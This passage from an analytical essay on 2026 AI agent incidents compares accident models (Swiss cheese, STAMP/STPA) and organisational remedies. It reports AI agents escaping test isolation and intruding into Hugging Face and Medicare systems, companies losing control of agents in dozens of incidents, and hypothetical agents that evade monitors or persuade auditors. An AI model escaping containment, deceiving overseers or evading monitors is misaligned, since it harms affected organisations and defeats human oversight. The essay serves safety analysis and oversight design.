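In the Medicare case, the best answers to "why" came from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, at a public hearing of a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as saying that people saw it as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He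 added that OpenAI had been trying to work out a standard for its own voluntary disclosures.

Kwon described what staff were thinking and what rule they lacked, which is the kind of information missing from the account of June 27. But he explained only the delay. He called the breach itself accidental and "not super-sophisticated". If a simple method was enough, the decisions behind the test environment deserve more attention.

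In November, Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* relayed a Reuters investigation that reported other organizational problems at OpenAI. Five people familiar with the matter said that security concerns had reached executives and the board. Reuters' sources also said that researchers often changed internal testing tools without a rigorous security check of each change. OpenAI replied that it regularly checks the security of its internal tools. Many of the concerns were about protecting company secrets, so they don't establish a cause of the July intrusion, but they show where an investigator could look.

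### Remedies: layers, authority and staff

| | New technical layers | Authority and escalation | Staff, schedules and resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan after Hugging Face | Stronger isolation, tighter network limits, wider monitoring of models' reasoning | Severity levels, named response teams, clearer rights to pause or stop work | None in the plan |
| Anthropic's changes | Automatic blocking of escape attempts, stronger isolation | Rules for outside evaluators, stricter grounds for dismissing a warning | About 150 engineers reassigned and most new features paused, in an effort begun in April |
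| Changes after the Medicare case | Live monitoring of models in training | OpenAI promises immediate notice; Australia plans mandatory reporting and a regulator | OpenAI gives alignment a larger share of its computing power |

OpenAI's plan contains 34 numbered measures. By a rough count, 28 are technical, and the other six set rules about when staff must act or who decides. None changes the size of a team or a release schedule. One of the six rules may matter more than most of the technical measures. Under that rule, OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

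On June 27 the evaluation continued because the responders saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, it would have stopped unless they could show that the alert was false. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but the company made it after learning what the attack looked like, and another alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

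Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. Under the new rule, OpenAI's staff could do the same within their 30 minutes, especially if most alerts are false and a pause would delay an important training run. A company could check for this by having someone outside the project review a sample of dismissed alerts every month.

Anthropic made much larger changes to how people spent their time. In early April it started a company-wide security effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their old jobs. Reason recommended this kind of change, and Anthropic began it before it knew about the incidents. But Anthropic writes that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Moving 150 engineers strengthened many defenses but didn't close the hole at Irregular,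 because the effort didn't cover it.

Anthropic has since asked every outside organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the isolation before each evaluation, confirm that every task is solvable, and monitor the model live, among other practices. These practices would have directly addressed the failures at Irregular. They will work better if Anthropic also checks that its partners follow them, since both sides had assumed that the environment was closed.

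OpenAI may also have moved about a quarter of the engineers responsible for production systems to security work in August, according to Reuters' source. If so, it presumably thought it had too few people on security before, but its report doesn't list staffing among the causes.

### The Columbia inquiry's wider scope

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven crew members. A piece of foam insulation had struck the wing during launch and damaged its heat protection. In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave NASA's organization as much weight as the physical cause.

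The board examined years of budget and staff cuts, and the pressure to complete a stage of the International Space Station by February 2004. It asked how NASA had come to accept foam strikes as routine, and why managers had not obtained the wing images that engineers wanted. It also found that managers had expected engineers to prove that the shuttle was in danger, when they should have wanted proof that it was safe. OpenAI's 30-minute rule corrects a similar problem. The board recommended a flight schedule that matched NASA's resources, and a technical authority independent of the shuttle program.

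The AI investigators had less time and a much narrower task than the Columbia board. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. The Columbia board had 13 members and more than 120 staff, worked for almost seven months and held more than 200 formal interviews. More importantly, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, all about the models, their instructions and the test. This scope excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies and the earlier incidents in training, which included the first warning signs.

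Within these limits, the investigators learned a lot about the agents' reasoning. But even the more ambitious inquiry METR wants might not examine managers' decisions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehavior and whether the developer's countermeasures would fix the root causes. The answers would explain why a model behaved badly. An inquiry modeled on the Columbia investigation would also ask why the company continued those training runs and what consequences someone would have faced for stopping them.

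The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI. The Columbia accident killed seven people and NASA is a public agency, while the Hugging Face intrusion caused no reported deaths. OpenAI also published its report about five weeks after discovering its agents' involvement, and other developers could use the technical findings right away. An organizational inquiry takes longer. NASA created the Columbia board and revised its charter to make it more independent after criticism from members of Congress. OpenAI could widen an inquiry in the same way, or let the embedded evaluators it promised in September question its staff.

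### The limits of self-reporting

The companies deserve some credit for what they disclosed. OpenAI published the advice of June 27 even though it reflects badly on the company, and Anthropic found incidents that the victims had missed. But this also shows how much the public depends on the companies' own searches. Kwon agreed at the Sydney hearing that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent its email.

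A company can also decide how much of what it finds to publish. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, reports that according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. If these figures are right, outsiders who relied on the company's disclosures knew of at most about a third of the incidents. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports the broader accusation that OpenAI knowingly ran dangerous models in a flawed test environment without enough oversight. These are one side's claims, but a court could examine the decisions that the technical report leaves out.

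Outside reviewers also depend on the company. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues. They took no payment and state that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They had so much material that they used AI agents to analyze it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, wanted companies to give investigators the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents.

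Anthropic described its July review as a "blameless postmortem", a practice meant to encourage people to speak openly about mistakes. Such a review can still identify the decisions that mattered. For example, Anthropic could explain how it and Irregular had divided responsibility for checking the network without naming the employee who forgot.

Australia now intends to rely less on voluntary reports. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that in November the government accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review. AI companies would have to report misaligned behavior and cyber incidents, and a regulator could evaluate models independently and impose large penalties. The review also recommended a new "failure to prevent" offense for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. To decide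 whether a company's steps were reasonable, a court would have to look at what its managers knew and chose, including how many people they assigned and which warnings they overruled.

The threat of prosecution could also make employees less willing to explain those choices. The Columbia board faced the same difficulty and promised witnesses confidentiality so that they would speak freely.

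## Accidents in which every safeguard works as designed

In each of the 2026 incidents, investigators could point to a safeguard that had failed, such as an open network connection or an alert that staff dismissed. Other accidents happen even though no safeguard fails. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, uses an example in her lectures from 1993, when an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw. The plane's software had a rule that kept the thrust reversers, which slow a plane after landing, from working in the air. Partly because the wheels slid on the water, the software registered the plane as still flying and blocked the reversers, exactly as the rule required. The pilots could not slow the plane in time, and it ran off the end of the runway, killing two people.

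Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare cite the 1999 crash of NASA's Mars Polar Lander as an accident in which no component failed. Investigators thought the legs had most likely jolted as they unfolded, producing a signal like that of a touchdown, and that the software had then shut off the engines about 40 meters above the ground. Engineers knew the legs could produce such signals, but the software's specification didn't mention this.

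Each of these parts would have passed a check against its specification. Leveson and others object that layered models miss such accidents because people who use them look for a hole in each layer. A defender of these models could answer that the gap in the specification was the hole, and Reason did count design flaws as latent conditions. That answer is fair, but more useful after an accident than before one. Inspecting the software alone would not have revealed the hole at Warsaw, because the danger came from the combination of the rule, the landing gear and a wet runway.

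### Controllers, feedback and constraints

Leveson's 2004 paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* introduced an alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. A system is safe while it stays within certain limits, called safety constraints, and accidents happen when its controls fail to keep it there.

A controller can be a person, a program or an institution. Dobbe lists four things every controller needs: a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to act, feedback about what is happening, and a model of the process it controls. Leveson argues that accidents often happen when a controller's model doesn't match reality. At Warsaw, the software could block the reversers and received signals from the landing gear, but its model of the plane was wrong. Its goal was also too narrow, since the rule covered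 the danger of reverse thrust in the air but not the danger of lacking it on a wet runway.

Controllers form a hierarchy. Pilots and software control the plane, and the airline controls the pilots through training and procedures. A regulator controls airlines and manufacturers through certificates and inspections, and a legislature controls the regulator through laws and budgets. Commands go down the hierarchy and feedback goes up. If pilots' reports of strange landings stop at the airline's head office, the regulator will keep approving the design because its information about the plane is out of date, even though each office may be following its own procedures.

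Managers and lawmakers therefore have a fixed place in Leveson's diagram, whereas managers disappeared from Reason's.

Analysts can apply STAMP before an accident with a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). They list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, draw the controllers and their feedback, ask how each command could be unsafe, and work out why that might happen. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to AI systems that learn by trial and error, adds a step for writing safety requirements. A command can be unsafe in four ways, as the order to pause an AI agent illustrates:

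- Nobody gives the order while the agent is doing harm.
- Someone gives it when pausing is itself dangerous, such as halfway through moving a clinic's records.
- Someone gives it too late or in the wrong order.
- The pause is too short or too long.

A list of safeguards would include the pause button in all four cases.

### A deletion that followed every rule

In an invented example, a developer asks an AI agent to repair a cleanup job. The job should delete files older than 90 days but lacks permission to delete anything in a shared folder. The agent gives the job permission. The folder also holds customers' backups, which the company has promised to keep for a year.

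| Part | Its specification | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Storage team | Keep backups in any approved folder | Used an approved folder |
| AI agent | Make the job delete files older than 90 days | Did so |
| Automated tests | Check that the job deletes old files and keeps new ones | Passed the change correctly |
| Human reviewer | Confirm that the code does what the developer asked | Confirmed it after 10 minutes |
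| Monitor | Report unusual permission changes within 30 minutes | Reported this one after 28 minutes |
| On-call engineer | Pause the agent within 30 minutes of an alert | Paused it after another 22 minutes |

The change took effect 15 minutes after the agent finished, and the job then took 20 minutes to delete the old backups. The engineer paused the agent 15 minutes after that. An earlier pause would not have saved all the backups, because pausing stopped the agent but not the job.

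Even if the monitor and the engineer were both twice as fast, the company would still lose backups, because the engineer would pause the agent after 25 minutes but the job would keep deleting. The system lacked two constraints. A new permission to delete files should not take effect until the monitor has reported and someone has dealt with any alert, and pausing an agent should also suspend its recent changes. The company could enforce both with the parts it already has.

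Reason's full model would also help here, since someone set the time limits separately and never compared them. But investigators who follow Reason start with a defense that failed and ask why. Here they would first have to notice that the defenses were incompatible.

The timing problem is realistic. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that Anthropic and OpenAI had both described monitoring their internal agents after a session ended. A monitor's warning could therefore arrive after the company had adopted the agent's code.

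### Dominoes and barriers

Leveson has also criticized the Swiss cheese model. Her harshest charge is that Reason reinvented the domino theory of H. W. Heinrich, who published a book on industrial accidents in 1931. Heinrich drew five dominoes, each knocking over the next: a worker's ancestry and social environment, a personal fault, an unsafe act or physical hazard, the accident, and the injury.

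Hopkins correctly answers that the two models use different kinds of cause. In a row of dominoes, the fall of the first is sufficient to bring down the last. In Reason's model, each barrier failure is necessary for the accident but none is sufficient, and if one barrier fails, the next will normally hold. Hopkins also rejects four of Leveson's claims, all of which Reason's writing on latent conditions contradicts: that Reason assumed a single root cause, emphasized human error, discounted systemic factors and ignored causes that began years earlier.

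Hopkins's defense also exposes a limit of the model. He writes that an accident would not have happened if any one of the barriers had "worked as intended". But at Warsaw, the rule against reverse thrust in the air worked as intended and contributed to the accident. Hopkins refutes the comparison with dominoes but doesn't answer the objection about safeguards that interact badly.

Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, offers a milder criticism, calling the Swiss cheese model "complex linear" because latent conditions and unsafe acts combine along a path to the accident. He contrasts it with systemic models, in which causes and effects influence each other. Larouzee and Le Coze reply that Reason's model is systemic because it covers the whole organization, including senior decision-makers. Both have a point, since they use "systemic" in different senses. The label "linear" doesn't help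 much in choosing a model anyway. In *Safety III* (2020), Leveson groups Hollnagel's own method with the domino and Swiss cheese models.

### Random holes and slow erosion

The MIT notes also object that the Swiss cheese model treats accidents as random events coming together, ignores common causes and doesn't explain why events occurred. This fairly describes the streamlined drawing, in which nothing connects the holes in different slices, but it is wrong about Reason's theory, in which one management decision can weaken several defenses. Hopkins adds that major accidents usually happen because barriers that should have been there were missing, often because of a few organizational causes.

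Critics have a stronger case when they call the model static. In a tribute to Reason, Dekker writes that the model remained "mostly mute about the processes behind the build-up of latent failures". Reason once added a mouse nibbling at a slice, but Dekker thinks the picture still showed the result of erosion rather than the process. By contrast, the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen concluded that organizations drift predictably toward higher risk, especially when pressure to cut costs dominates.

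Reason explained why executives have a motive to let defenses weaken, but unlike Vaughan's work on the normalization of deviance, his 1990 paper doesn't describe how they weaken from month to month. Larouzee and Le Coze point to Reason's 1995 diagram, which has two-way arrows and defines an accident as a loss of control over risks. The diagram closely resembles STAMP, but they know of no later publication that used it. They also accept that Rasmussen's account of people adapting to their circumstances links individual behavior to accidents more explicitly than the pathogen metaphor does.

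Hopkins's reply to Dekker deals with other arguments. In a 2015 book, Dekker linked the Swiss cheese model to Newton's physics and claimed that the model requires large accidents to have equally large causes. Hopkins answers convincingly that a light pull on a trigger can kill someone without breaking any law of physics, and that nothing in Reason's model rules out small causes.

Their arguments about hindsight are more evenly matched. Dekker doubts the value of looking back from an accident, partly because knowing the outcome distorts people's judgment. Hopkins agrees that this is a danger when assigning blame, but considers hindsight an advantage for preventing accidents. He is too confident, because people who want only to prevent accidents can still mistake a harmless condition for a cause, as in the earlier example of two industries.

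Dekker also gives an example of what can go wrong when people take the layers literally. Some hospitals tried to prevent drug errors by giving nurses bright vests that read "do not disturb". The vests made interruptions more likely, because colleagues could now find the nurses easily on a busy ward. They made nurses visible, as designed, but nobody had considered how this would affect everyone else. A hospital that followed Reason's full model might have looked at why colleagues needed to interrupt the nurses.

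Larouzee and Le Coze defend Reason more broadly, writing that, as far as they know, all the critics attack the version in the BMJ article and neglect his earlier ones. This clears Reason of several charges, but much of the criticism still applies to AI documents, even where it is unfair to him, because they mostly borrowed the drawing.

Larouzee and Le Coze also suggest that critics had academic reputations to make and consulting services to sell. The same suspicion could apply to Reason and Wreathall, who ran their own consulting company, but it has no bearing on whose model is better.

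One weakness of STAMP is that it is about as hard to refute as Reason's model, because after an accident an analyst can almost always describe some control as inadequate. A fairer test is whether, before an accident, people who use STAMP find dangers that others miss.

### Hazard analyses of AI

Dobbe applied Leveson's ideas to AI systems in public use. One example is software that predicts where crime will occur. Its developers may reduce bias in the predictions, but if officers already patrol some neighborhoods too heavily, they will make more arrests there, and those arrests become training data for the next version. To find this hazard, an analyst has to include the police force as part of the system being analyzed.

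*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) uses the same reasoning to criticize the January 2025 international report. It welcomes the report's mention of system safety but contrasts the dominant technical understanding of safety with Leveson's lessons. Researchers have since used STPA with public bodies as well. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) applies it to the registers in which governments list the algorithms they use, because many people still struggle to understand the information in them.

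*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examines a hypothetical company that uses an AI agent for its own research but doesn't fully trust it. Some of the possible causes of accidents it identifies are technical, such as a faulty memory reset, and others are organizational. In one scenario, security staff detect an attempt to steal data but delay shutting the agent down, because the company wants the research finished and they lack the authority to overrule its research leaders. A list of the company's safeguards would include theft detection and a shutdown procedure, but it wouldn't reveal this problem.

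Carlucci and colleagues used public documents to model a typical frontier developer that uses a coding agent internally. They combined STPA with STECA, which checks a written plan for missing controllers and feedback, and Hollnagel's FRAM, which looks at how ordinary variations in people's work can add up to an accident. The table compares some of their findings with what a list of layers would show.

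| Analysis | Finding | What a list of layers would show |
|---|---|---|
| Mylius | Security staff can't enforce a shutdown that research leaders oppose | Detection and a shutdown procedure |
| Carlucci and colleagues, STPA | The right order to stop an agent comes too late, because an alert or approval takes time | A stop command |
| Carlucci and colleagues, STECA | Documents name someone who can expand an agent's use but nobody who can restrict it | Limits on the agent's use |
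| Carlucci and colleagues, FRAM | Reviewers read the agent's explanation with its code, and tend to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently | Human review |
| Carlucci and colleagues, FRAM | The same policies govern developers, agents, reviewers and monitors, and gradually loosen all of them | Four separate safeguards |

The last finding describes the erosion that Dekker found missing from Reason's model. Staff grant exceptions to access rules, remove alerts that have never caught a real problem, and leave review rules unchanged while the agents produce more code. Each choice is reasonable, and the same pressures for productivity and fewer alarms lead to all of them. Suppose a reviewer has five hours a day for reviews and receives 30 changes, which allows 10 minutes for each. If the agents begin to produce 120 changes a day, the reviewer has only 2.5 minutes for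 each, even though everyone still follows the company's rule that a person must review every change.

A new model can immediately create a similar gap if the monitors are still designed for the old one. Carlucci and colleagues also describe a slower problem, in which agents' habits become the standard for judging later work as the agents write more of a company's code and tests. The tests may then contain the same bias they are meant to detect.

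These analyses have limits. Carlucci and colleagues found no named person or team responsible for pausing or restricting an agent, keeping access rules up to date, assessing catastrophic risks or reporting incidents, but the developers may have assigned these jobs without publishing the names. The analysts had no operational data, so they couldn't confirm that any of the patterns occurs in practice, and they deliberately didn't rank them. They acknowledge that another team using the same documents would probably find different hazards. None of these researchers compared their results with those of a second team that analysed the same system using a list of layers. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find similar problems.

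FRAM also doesn't suit a deceptive AI system that is trying to evade its monitors, because it assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. Mylius did include such a system in his STPA, and in one of his scenarios an agent persuades a human auditor to approve a bad solution. But STPA can only show how an agent might get around its controls, not whether a particular agent would try.

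Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, observe that an AI system can behave exactly as its developers trained it to and still create a hazard. They wrote prompts to help analysts find such cases. Their framework deals with simple control systems and doesn't yet fully cover groups of agents or AI systems that modify their own training. They don't address whether anyone should build more capable systems, though STPA can begin at the design stage, when hazards are easiest to remove.

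Cost is another common objection. Mylius cites a Google trial in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a system. According to Google, knowing about these defects earlier would probably have let it prevent at least four major incidents. AI tools could make the work cheaper, and Carlucci and colleagues used language models to suggest scenarios, but such tools need checking too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI-assisted safety tools and finds hazards such as a tampered system description that steers the analysis, or a report issued with unresolved errors.

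### Two sections of a textbook

*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) presents the Swiss cheese model and organizational causes as different kinds of explanation. Its safety engineering chapter covers the Swiss cheese model under "Component Failure Accident Models and Methods" and organizational causes under "Systemic Factors" (section titles as listed in *References*, a Clawdemy study guide).

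This fits the 2000 drawing but not Reason's 1990 version, which was mostly about the organization. A student who learns the model from the textbook could reasonably conclude that Reason left organizations out and later researchers had to add them.

The classification also helps explain why Hendrycks and his colleagues discussed managers at length in 2023 but left them out of their Swiss cheese figure. Much of their thinking about organizations probably came from other researchers. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), which Hendrycks wrote with Mazeika, describes safety as "an emergent property" of a complex system of people and technology, and includes a diagram of a control structure. It mentions defense in depth separately, as a way to layer safety measures. A year later, Hendrycks and his colleagues cited Perrow's book on accidents and Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*. These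 citations make it likely that they drew on other researchers, but can't show where each idea came from.

Writing on AI took up the idea of latent conditions this way, usually under other names. Examples include access rules that nobody updates and security staff who lack authority. Both weaknesses exist before any accident, and someone with power over the organization could correct them. The new terms keep most of Reason's meaning, because he had already attributed executives' neglect of safety to poor feedback. In STPA, analysts also identify who controls each part of the system, which makes it harder to leave managers out.

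Carlucci and colleagues also propose general indicators of the kind Reason wanted: how long staff take to act on an alert, how much agent-written code each reviewer receives, and how many exceptions to the access rules exist and how old they are. Developers would publish summaries and give the full figures to an auditor in confidence, since the details could help an attacker. Unlike the answers to most of Tripod Delta's questions, these figures come from records that a developer's computers may already keep.

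So far, this approach has influenced researchers more than companies. Mylius found that developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops and discussions with experts but described no systematic method for finding hazards. He recommended that a company start with a small trial, in which one or two people spend a few weeks learning STPA and then apply it to a single threat.
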